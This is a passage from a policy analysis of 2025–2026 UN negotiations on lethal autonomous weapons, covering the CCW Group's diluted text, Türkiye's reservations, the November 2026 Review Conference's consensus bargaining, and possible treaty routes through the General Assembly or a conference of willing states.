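Negotiators dropped another measure near the end of the talks. The December text would have required states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example through machine learning during the attack. Türkiye's delegate was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters on Friday afternoon. Norway reported the following week that a requirement for human authorisation of such changes was not in the final text. The omission matters because these changes are the most likely way for an approved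 weapon to become one that was never approved.

### Measures over a weapon's life, and accountability

The wording on legal reviews of new weapons appeared to get stronger, changing from "should" in December to "must" by Friday afternoon. But in den Bosch had rewritten parts of the draft to allow for differences in states' obligations, and Türkiye took "must" to apply only where a state already had a duty to conduct reviews. If Türkiye's reading is right, the change adds nothing for governments without that duty, which are the ones that most need it.

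The agreed text omits the December draft's request that states review a weapon after any change with a significant impact on how it identifies, selects and engages targets. Ireland was disappointed by the omission.

The Group added requirements for predictability, reliability and traceability and deleted them again within nine months. None of the three words appears in the December 2025 version of the rolling text, although Brazil's delegate said that they had been "present in all the previous versions". The June version did include them, according to Ireland, and the July draft required weapons to be explainable as well.

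A weaker requirement replaced them. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon works in different circumstances and what effects to expect. He had changed the wording on Thursday because it is difficult to ensure that anyone understands. States have to make understanding possible but don't have to ensure it, so giving an officer a good manual would presumably be enough, even if the officer didn't read it.

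The text still includes a request for states to reduce bias, as Norway noted, although Mexico had wanted firmer provisions. France listed the technical details of testing among the subjects that experts still had to work out. The lack of those details is a large omission, given how badly Shaya's vehicle recognition software performed in unfamiliar places.

The provisions on accountability changed least. The statement that accountability for decisions to use these weapons cannot pass to a machine, which the ICRC welcomed, was already in the December draft. Under that draft, states were also to set up effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. On Thursday, In den Bosch shortened one of the accountability paragraphs, probably the one on investigations, so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters.

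| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons it covers | Those that "can identify, select, and engage a target" | Similar, but the main sentence mentions loss of life, and there is an exception for a "specific group of targets" |
| Use of weapons with unpredictable effects | Prohibited | Deleted |
| Making or transferring weapons that no one could use lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Deleted on 3 September |
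| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Use only against military objects | States should ensure it | Deleted by June |
| Changes that a weapon makes to its own mission | Not without human intervention | Deleted |
| Legal reviews | "Should" | "Must", but according to each state's own obligations |
| New reviews after modification | "Should" | Deleted |
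| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Not mentioned | Added by June, deleted in September |
| Accountability cannot pass to machines | Included | Kept |

### Türkiye's reservations

Türkiye's delegate had prepared a statement to read at the adoption, but read it on Friday afternoon because the adoption was being delayed into the night. In treaty law, a reservation lets a state join a treaty without accepting a particular rule. This text was not binding, so Türkiye did not need a reservation and was trying to control how others would use the text later.

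Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, was mainly concerned about the word "must". It said that each "must" only reflects duties that a state already has, and that accepting these phrases did not mean recognising them as customary law. Customary law develops from what states do and what they accept as legally required, so a lawyer might one day cite a text that no government opposed as evidence of such acceptance.

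Türkiye also said that control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. It understood the paragraph on mission parameters to permit autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within limits a person had authorised beforehand. By that night the Group had apparently deleted the requirement that had worried Türkiye. Türkiye also said that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research and industry or oblige anyone to share source code or training data. It has its own industry to protect, including STM, which makes the Kargu-2.

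The most consequential reservation came from Türkiye, which recalled its position that the Group's work should be neither a step towards a legally binding instrument nor the basis for one. That same week, 47 states backed a statement calling for the report to be used for that purpose. Both sides could accept the text because it leaves open whether the work should lead to a binding instrument.

### Dilution or a common base

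Austria said the level of ambition was "quite below our expectations", and Switzerland, New Zealand and Mexico had also wanted more. The ICRC's delegate called the report a "missed opportunity", because it mostly recalls general principles and does not turn them into guidance for the people who develop and use these weapons. Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report does not fully reflect the progress made in the Group. Before the text was public, other campaigners were already criticising leading countries for dragging their feet, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

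The criticism that the text was diluted is fair. Several of the removed provisions had been in the draft for months, and the text became weaker even after supporters had called it the minimum they could accept. Switzerland had warned on Thursday that further deletions could jeopardize the whole package. It accepted them anyway, presumably because the governments that wanted an agreed text had more to lose if the Group adopted nothing.

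The argument for the text is that it gave a common starting point to governments that had disagreed for over a decade. The American delegate singled out the characterization, which had "long eluded us", and the explanation of human control. Germany's delegate had also wanted more, but after a few nights' rest thought it an excellent result, "given the differences in positions". The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had reached consensus, though consensus here means only that none of them formally objected.

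These governments had endorsed guiding principles in 2019, but those principles did not describe the weapons. The September 2026 text does, so Russia and the United States can no longer easily argue that negotiations are premature because nobody knows what an autonomous weapon is. They can still argue that nobody agrees on what to forbid, and what happened on the last night in Geneva supports that argument. Austria, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC all concluded that the text was good enough to start negotiations. That is sensible, provided the negotiators treat the text as a minimum and restore what the Group removed.

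The ICRC had asked the Group in August to keep certain parts of the draft and add others. The agreed text fell short of those requests, and of the ICRC's longer-standing demands, on weapons and targets, but came closer on human responsibility.

| What the ICRC wanted | What governments agreed |
|---|---|
| A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons | No ban |
| A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons | In the July draft, but not in the final text |
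| Use only against objects that are military by nature | Not included |
| Specific limits on how armies use other autonomous weapons | Some basic measures of control, but little specific guidance |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons | Only that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects |
| A new legal review after relevant modifications | Not included |
| A broad description of the weapons | Mostly achieved, with an exception for a "specific group of targets" |
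| Human control over the use of force | "Control and human judgement" required, without a standard for how much |
| Accountability that stays with people | Included |
| A legally binding instrument | Left open |

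## The November 2026 Review Conference and the rule of consensus

When the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, governments already had an agreed text and had to decide whether to turn it into a treaty. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards negotiating a treaty. The talks overran by most of a night and ended with an agreement to draft an instrument by 2028, which may or may not be a treaty.

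Most members had wanted more. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) relayed a Swissinfo report that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating binding rules. Those countries did not get the rules because the Convention's members decide by consensus.

### How one objection changes a text

Under the consensus rule, the president presents a text to the delegations and asks whether anyone objects, without holding a vote. If nobody objects, the text is adopted. A government that dislikes the text can stay silent, and many do, but an objection from any state, whether Russia or Nauru, blocks it.

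Suppose that 127 of the 128 members want to negotiate a protocol and the last will accept only more discussion. The others cannot outvote that government, so the president looks for wording it will accept. It has little reason to tell him the most it would accept, because the next draft will probably be weaker if it waits. The others could refuse to weaken the text, but then the conference would produce nothing, which suits a government that thinks existing law is sufficient.

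On the last day, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands" (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026). He was being honest, but he also showed Russia that Brazil would accept a weak text rather than none.

Much the same thing had probably happened in September. Citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, the Washington Post later reported that American and Russian representatives had removed several safeguards from the Group's draft, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

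Supporters of strict rules can use the veto too. In 2011 the United States and other large producers wanted a protocol to the Convention that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 governments objected that this was too weak, and the talks collapsed. Many of those governments could accept that outcome because they had already joined a stricter treaty of their own. In November 2026 the supporters of rules on autonomous weapons had no such treaty.

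Unlike many international bodies, the Convention's meetings do not let a majority settle even procedural disputes. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus there "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*).

Stop Killer Robots pointed out in August that under Article 8 of the Convention, a majority of 65 members could have a conference convened to negotiate a protocol. In September, Panama suggested exploring this option. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt new protocols in the same way as the Convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could therefore have a conference convened but still be unable to adopt a protocol.

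Singapore's delegate made a serious argument for consensus at the September preparatory meeting. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate said that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons did not join. If supporters have to satisfy Russia and the United States, the result should be something both can accept.

However, Russia could let other countries adopt a protocol and avoid any new legal duties by not joining it. If it blocks the text anyway, it must be worried about something else, most likely political pressure, since a weapon becomes harder to sell and to justify publicly once most countries have agreed to ban it.

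### From 42 states to 76

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the year before the conference. In Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), three observers and 39 members of the Convention, including France, Germany and Pakistan, said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.

Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined them that November, as Stop Killer Robots reported in *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). The working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted to the annual meeting lists 44 states rather than 46 because it omits Malawi and Samoa. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, and had no time to discuss the paper.

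The largest increase came in March 2026, when 26 more countries declared their support at the Group's session, some of them through a statement by the African members. The figures come from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions for Stop Killer Robots.

| Date | States newly ready to negotiate on the Group's text | Total |
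|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | 42 |
| November 2025 | 4 | 46 |
| March 2026 | 26 | 72 |
| September 2026 | 4 | 76 |

Of the 76 states, 70 were members of the Convention, which is more than half of its membership. But the count overstates support for a treaty, because these states had said they were ready to negotiate "an instrument", and some had never said it should be binding. They had also endorsed drafts from between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the Group made its last cuts. A wider count by the same organisation found 130 states that had at some point supported a binding instrument in general, though not all belong to the Convention.

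Support for a binding instrument was also lower among the countries that spoke most. In March, 26 countries made at least five statements each, with Russia speaking most often. Half of the 26 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

### What each side proposed

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed before the conference that it launch negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The proposal under discussion was for a binding protocol by 2028, and Løvold reported that a dozen states backed a one-year deadline.

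These governments thought the experts had done what they could. Austria's delegate had said in September that another mandate to deliberate would not resolve any of the outstanding issues. Panama doubted that such meetings would be worth their cost, and wanted to cut them from ten days a year to at most five if the conference merely renewed the old mandate.

France and Germany had signed Brazil's statement but did not insist on a treaty. In September France said the new mandate could be a negotiating mandate, then added that it would work towards any mandate everyone could accept. Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument" but did not say whether it should be binding. France, Germany, Belgium and Singapore had circulated a paper that set out a range of options. Switzerland preferred a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and non-binding parts, an idea raised again on the last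 night.

Britain was more cautious and had not joined Brazil's statement. Its delegate asked for a mandate that could "command broad support" but did not call for negotiations. Article 36 complained that the British approach "does not do justice to the seriousness of the issues". Britain, France and Germany probably wanted rules that the United States would accept partly because they all expect to fight alongside American forces.

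#### The United States

The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that the American plan was a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. In September the American delegate had asked for more sessions each year, subgroups of legal and technical specialists, and voluntary exchanges about how armies apply the law. Some of this is sensible, since specialists are better qualified than ambassadors to work out, for example, when a modified weapon needs a new legal review.

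However, this technology can change a lot in five years. The full-scale war in Ukraine had lasted less than five years when the conference met, and in that time small drones had gone from a useful extra to one of the war's main weapons.

A non-binding agreement would also fit American policy at home. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgement. The United States told the Group in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level suits every weapon and situation. It added that human judgement does not require manual control of the weapon. An officer who decides where, when and why to launch a munition may therefore exercise enough judgement even if software picks the target.

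The Pentagon's directive normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before it is developed and again before it is used in the field, although there are exemptions, such as for supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in an urgent case. Campaigners want a treaty because it would be much harder to change, which also gives the Pentagon a good reason not to want one.

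#### Russia, China, India and Israel

Russia sees no need for new rules and wanted the Group to remain "a forum for discussions". Its delegate called the Convention the best place to deal with autonomous weapons and said that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Keeping the subject in the Convention lets Russia block new rules, because it has a veto there and would not have one in a treaty process that other countries organised.

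China said very little. In September its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. Since 2018 China has said it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it has described them very narrowly. The features it listed that year include being impossible to stop once started and being able to learn to exceed what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on these terms would restrict China very little.

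India's delegate gave the most openly strategic reasons. India wanted more time for deliberation, no stigma on new technologies and no obstacles to legitimate research, and said that states "inhabit different security realities". India borders China and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed. It fought a short conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, and both sides used drones heavily. Pakistan wants a binding treaty, perhaps partly because it would restrain a richer neighbour.

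The Straits Times reports that Israel also opposes binding rules. Israel is a leading maker of autonomous weapons, including the radar-hunting Harpy, and argued at earlier Geneva meetings that autonomy can have humanitarian as well as military advantages.

### Cheating, verification and lives

Behind these positions are three worries about what a treaty would do to an army that obeyed it.

Rivals might sign a treaty and then cheat. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. Cheating on autonomous weapons would be easier, because an army could buy thousands of remotely piloted drones and wait until a war began to install the software that lets them choose their own targets, keeping it on a server until then. If both sides then jammed each other's radio links, only the cheating side's drones would still work.

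A treaty like the one the ICRC wants would limit the disadvantage to an army that obeyed it while its enemy did not. The army could still use autonomous weapons against tanks, radars and incoming missiles. Under Article 7 of the Convention, members that have accepted a protocol are bound by it in their relations with each other, but generally not towards an enemy that has neither accepted it nor agreed to apply it. If Russia neither joined nor applied the protocol, a neighbour that had joined would not have to follow it when fighting Russia.

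A rival that joined and cheated would be a bigger problem, because a member must give a year's notice to leave the Convention or a protocol, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over. Governments take this kind of risk seriously. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, because they feared a Russian attack and wanted mines to defend their borders.

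Violations would also be hard to detect. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite pictures, but they cannot see whether a drone in a warehouse needs a pilot's command to attack. Even if they could examine its software, the army could install a different version the next day.

In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, proposed a way for armies to prove that a person had chosen the target of an attack. Armies would keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered, and publish a digital fingerprint of the record that revealed nothing about the attack. If investigators asked about a suspicious strike, the army could show them the record, and they could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had altered it. This would work for governments that want to prove their innocence, but others could say that the enemy had destroyed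 the record.

Some rules would be easier to check than others. If a treaty banned target profiles that represent people, a captured drone with a category for "person" in its targeting code would be strong evidence that its owner had broken the rule. A rule requiring officers to exercise enough judgement would be harder to check, because wreckage could not show whether they had done so. The difficulty of verification is therefore a much better reason to write specific rules than to have none. States already ban the shooting of prisoners, though they have never demanded advance proof that their enemies will comply.

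The last worry is that giving up autonomous drones would get soldiers killed. Drone pilots have to work close enough to the front for the enemy to hunt them, so an army that replaces them with software will lose fewer people. But the ban would restrain the enemy's drones too, and infantrymen would gain most if no drone searched the trenches for them on its own. Whether an army benefited would depend on how well both sides complied and which was shorter of soldiers. An outnumbered defender such as Ukraine has a real case against the ban, and a stronger one than Russia, which has the larger army.

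A good treaty would have to account for cheating and the difficulty of verification, but neither is a reason to refuse to negotiate, because negotiators would work on both problems. A government may refuse simply because it already knows it wants these weapons.

### The dispute over observers

The trouble began on 12 and 13 November, before the conference, when the members of the Convention's protocols on mines and on explosive remnants of war held their annual meetings. Russia would not agree to the agendas unless the meetings restricted when observer organisations could speak. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda.

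Løvold wrote that Russia's real target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted all observers to wait for a single slot at the end of the day and to speak "in a non-politicised manner". If any member complained that observers had broken this condition, the slot would end at once.

Ireland, which held the EU Council presidency, called the rule "a prospective veto" over what observers say. It would also have applied to the ICRC and to campaigners, whose expertise is most useful while delegations are still debating. The United States also objected to Russia's conditions, so the two governments were not working together on everything.

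On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). It is unclear whether Russia did this to delay the debate on autonomous weapons. It had made the same demand at two unrelated meetings, which suggests that it cared about the EU. But the conference had only five days, and losing a day hurt the governments that wanted a decision far more than it hurt Russia.

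### The last two days

By Tuesday delegations had begun discussing the main subject. Pakistan told the conference that it faced "one defining decision" on which the Convention's credibility depended. A clear majority backed the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

The bargaining then took place in private. Løvold wrote the fullest account of it. He works for Lex International, an organisation that wants a treaty, so he judges Russia and the United States as an opponent. His record of the changing drafts is more specific, and the conference president later confirmed its most important detail, the change of verb.

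| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts "with the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
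| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

On Thursday the drafters put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording that not everyone has accepted. The term "framework protocol" appeared on Friday and puzzled delegates, because the Convention is already a framework with protocols attached. The term may have appealed because it included the word "protocol" but would commit states to very little.

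The conference was due to end at six on Friday evening. Russia repeatedly raised objections and proposed small amendments that day. As the deadline approached, Russian and American delegates gathered around the president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. One diplomat told Reuters that positions were converging, while another called them "very, very entrenched".

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized the delegation to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. This may have been true or a tactic. The other delegations could not check at two in the morning in Geneva, which was four in Moscow. Either way, it was hard for them to bargain with a delegation that said it had no authority to concede.

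The supporters of a treaty made most of the concessions. By two o'clock they had given up any commitment to a binding instrument, and when Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", they gave up those words too. They could have refused, as the opponents of the weak protocol on cluster munitions did in 2011, but the Group's mandate was about to expire, and without a new one the Convention would have had no body working on autonomous weapons.

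### What the mandate settles

Governments agreed to produce an instrument, which is more than the "set of elements of an instrument" they asked the Group for in 2023. They will work on it within the Convention over two years, the period treaty supporters wanted and a much shorter one than in the American plan. They will decide by consensus, so each government will have the same veto over the finished text that Russia had over the mandate.

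The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" matters less than the hours spent on it suggest. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal to set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty, so Russia knows that the verb does not rule one out. The supporters lost more by giving up the noun "protocol". The 2019 mandate called for a convention, whereas this one calls for an "instrument", which could also be a political declaration or a code of conduct.

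CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) confirms that the agreement leaves the legal force of future measures open. Their content is also open, because the mandate no longer includes the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" and does not require the drafters to ban anything. Nevertheless, The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that Thöni told AFP the process should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows but states can regulate. This restates the two-part structure of prohibitions and restrictions. Supporters can quote Thöni in 2027, but Russia can answer that it agreed to the text and not to the president's description of it.

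The drafting will take place in 2027 and 2028. The Group needed 30 days of formal meetings over three years to agree on its elements. At the same rate of ten days a year, the drafters would have only 20 days to write the instrument, and they would start with the disagreements the Group left unresolved.

If negotiations produced a protocol, the convention's members would still have to adopt it by consensus at a later meeting. It would then enter into force six months after 20 states had accepted it. The protocols on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war each took almost three years from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, even a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would probably not bind anyone before 2031, eight years after Guterres and Spoljaric first asked for a treaty by 2026.

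### Verdicts on the result

UN and Swiss officials were fairly positive about the mandate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward in humanitarian disarmament. Switzerland had presided over the conference, which gave it some reason to welcome any result.

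Campaigners were disappointed. The New Indian Express reported that Stop Killer Robots described a "watered-down mandate" with no clear path to a binding instrument. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said the mandate did not provide the urgent action needed. Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said governments had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

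Tegmark's criticism is slightly unfair, because the members now have to write something by a set date, whereas in 2021 they agreed only to keep discussing. Fihn's criticism is harder to answer, because the governments that would not accept a binding treaty in November 2026 can refuse one in 2028 under the same consensus rule, and the mandate gives them no reason to change their minds.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said the outcome "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework". Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from autonomous weapons would have to pursue rules elsewhere.

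## Ways to a treaty outside the Convention

Any group of governments can write a treaty wherever it likes, and the treaty binds those that join. If one country blocks a binding text on autonomous weapons in 2028, supporters have two main ways around its veto. They can ask the UN General Assembly to open negotiations, or one of them can host a conference and invite any government willing to negotiate.

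### A mandate from the General Assembly

The General Assembly has 193 members, none of which has a veto. It passes resolutions by a simple majority, or by two-thirds on important questions, and abstentions don't count as votes. In December 2016 it voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold a conference on banning nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution but could not block it. The conference could also decide by vote, and it adopted a treaty the following July by 122 to 1.

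Supporters can also take a text to the Assembly after a state has blocked it elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. If the drafters in Geneva nearly finish a binding text on autonomous weapons in 2028 and only Russia objects, supporters could try the same approach. It would work only if the text still contained worthwhile provisions after any concessions to Russia.

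### A conference of willing states

A government that hosts treaty talks can set their aim before they begin. In 1996 the Convention's members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised delegates at a meeting in Ottawa by inviting them back to sign a complete ban before the end of 1997. Norway took a similar approach to cluster munitions after the Convention's members failed to agree on negotiations in 2006. At the first conference Norway held, 46 governments committed to finishing a treaty by 2008.

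Governments that oppose the aim can stay away, or attend and be outvoted. The United States joined the final talks on the landmine treaty in Oslo and asked for an exception for the Korean border, among other changes. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. Under a consensus rule, it could have blocked the treaty until they accepted its changes.

The General Assembly is a convenient place to negotiate because every country already has diplomats in New York and the UN would run the meetings. Russia and the United States would take part, and they could slow the work but not veto it. A separate conference could move faster, but somebody would have to pay for it, and its treaty might seem to represent only a few committed countries. Austria is the most obvious host, since it led the Assembly's first two resolutions on autonomous weapons and held an international conference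 on them in Vienna in 2024.

### The Assembly's votes since 2023

All members of the Assembly vote on each disarmament resolution twice, first in the First Committee and a few weeks later in the full Assembly, or plenary. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Plenary | Opponents in the plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
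| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

In October 2026 the First Committee approved another resolution on autonomous weapons with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The plenary has probably passed it too, since it was adopting that year's disarmament texts by early December, when Wan and Cao (2026), of the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reported that it had passed a text from China.

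Small changes in these totals mean little, because they often depend on which states are present for the vote. The rise from 161 to 166 in 2024 came from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The list of opponents is more informative. Niger voted against the 2023 text in the First Committee, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, but did not vote against it in the plenary. India opposed the first resolution but neither of the next two.

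The United States, by contrast, voted against the resolution in 2025. It also opposed a related resolution on military AI that year, having supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US complaint that the military AI text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to global governance of a critical technology. That text mostly arranged three days of talks, so the United States would presumably oppose a mandate to negotiate a treaty much more strongly.

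None of the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons launched negotiations. In 2023 it asked Guterres to collect governments' views in a report. In 2024 it arranged talks in New York open to every country, including those outside the Convention. The talks lasted two days in May 2025, according to *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) by Mei Ching Liu of RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore. The 2025 resolution sent the matter back to Geneva by asking the Convention's members to work towards completing their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations".

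Governments voted on that request separately, which gives a better idea of how many would support a treaty mandate. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, the plenary kept the paragraph by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions. A milder paragraph encouraging further exchanges got 147 votes and no opposition, so the mention of negotiations lost only about nine votes. The 138 votes are also far more than the 113 that were enough to start the nuclear talks. But these governments were endorsing future negotiations in the context of the Convention, and some would probably vote against moving the work to New York, especially if the United States asked them to.

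### Four earlier treaties

Governments have used both of these routes, as well as the Convention itself, to ban weapons before.

| Treaty | Route | Speed | Who joined | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Protocol to the Convention, by consensus | Under two years from the first expert meetings to adoption | About 110 states, including the United States, Russia and China | No army is known to have brought them into general use |
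| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Conference of willing states, led by Canada | 14 months from invitation to signing | Over 160 states at its peak, without the United States, Russia or China | Members destroyed over 55 million mines |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Conference of willing states, led by Norway | 15 months from first conference to adoption | About 110 states, without the United States, Russia or China | Members destroyed almost 1.5 million munitions |
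| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | General Assembly mandate, by vote | Under seven months from mandate to adoption | 74 states by October 2025, none with nuclear weapons | No country has given up a warhead because of it |

The protocol on blinding lasers is the only one of the four that the main military powers joined. The Convention's members wrote it in under two years but have discussed autonomous weapons for 13, and armies had much less use for blinding lasers than they have for autonomous drones. The protocol is therefore weak evidence that the Convention works if everyone is patient.

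Negotiators finished the nuclear treaty fastest, partly because no country with nuclear weapons took part. Their absence is also why the treaty has done the least to reduce the number of weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same problem if only countries without a drone industry joined it.

The mine ban treaty is the most encouraging precedent. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaigners, recorded over 9,000 casualties from mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. By 2024 the number had risen above 6,000, with the most in Myanmar, which never joined. The treaty evidently saved many people in countries that accepted it but could do much less for people elsewhere.

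### Whether a ban affects countries that stay outside

Supporters of these treaties argue that a ban can stigmatise a weapon even among governments that reject the ban, and there is some evidence for this. The United States never joined the mine ban, but it used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them after political opposition made it hard to get export sales approved.

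The stigma against cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines weakened during the war in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and agreed to send anti-personnel mines in 2024. Russia has used both heavily.

Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatise than landmines or cluster munitions. A doctor can recognise a mine injury, and a journalist can photograph unexploded bomblets in a field, but a government that let a drone select its own targets could claim that somebody had been flying it.

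A treaty might have more effect on sales. DoDAAM added a lock to its sentry gun because customers feared mistakes. A company would find it harder to advertise drones that hunt people if most of its potential customers had promised not to buy them. Members could also stop their firms from supplying parts, but that would do little to limit the use of cheap civilian computers like the ones in the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia.

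### The European withdrawals from the mine ban

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, and *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) attributes the withdrawals to Russian threats. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and does not let a country at war complete a withdrawal. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

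These governments left the mine ban treaty because a Russian invasion, which had seemed unlikely when they joined, now seemed possible. Their view of what mines do to children had not changed. Any ban on a useful weapon faces the same problem, because the countries most likely to need the weapon are also most likely to leave.

Still, about 160 countries remain in the mine ban treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia. In late 2025, when the withdrawals were already under way, the General Assembly endorsed the ban by 159 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions. Only Russia voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The five countries that left obeyed the treaty through its six-month notice period, when they could have bought mines secretly, so it still had some force even over frightened governments.

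A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to maintain than the ban on mines. A country that has destroyed its mines needs factories and time to replace them, whereas an army might be able to make its drones autonomous just by updating their software. Neighbouring countries would therefore have less warning and more reason to prepare in advance. Poland's abstention on the Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons suggests that it is already wary.

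### Strength or participation

A treaty outside the Convention could ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons outright, a ban that Russia and the United States would not accept in Geneva. The treaty would not bind those two countries, and it probably would not bind China or Israel either. These four countries make many of the most advanced weapons. Signing the treaty would not immediately make Ukrainian or Russian soldiers safer.

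Supporters cannot get a strong treaty that Russia joins, so their realistic alternative to a treaty outside the Convention is a weak text or none. Larger countries could also join such a treaty. Britain, France and Germany joined the bans on mines and cluster munitions although the United States did not, and they have kept fighting alongside American forces. A ban on autonomous weapons would affect some large armies and arms companies if these three countries joined, but it would be mostly symbolic if they stayed out, as they did from the nuclear ban.

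Supporters should not try to solve the problem by making the treaty's entry into force depend on ratification by the major powers, because that would again let Russia block it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named countries, and 30 years later it is still not in force.

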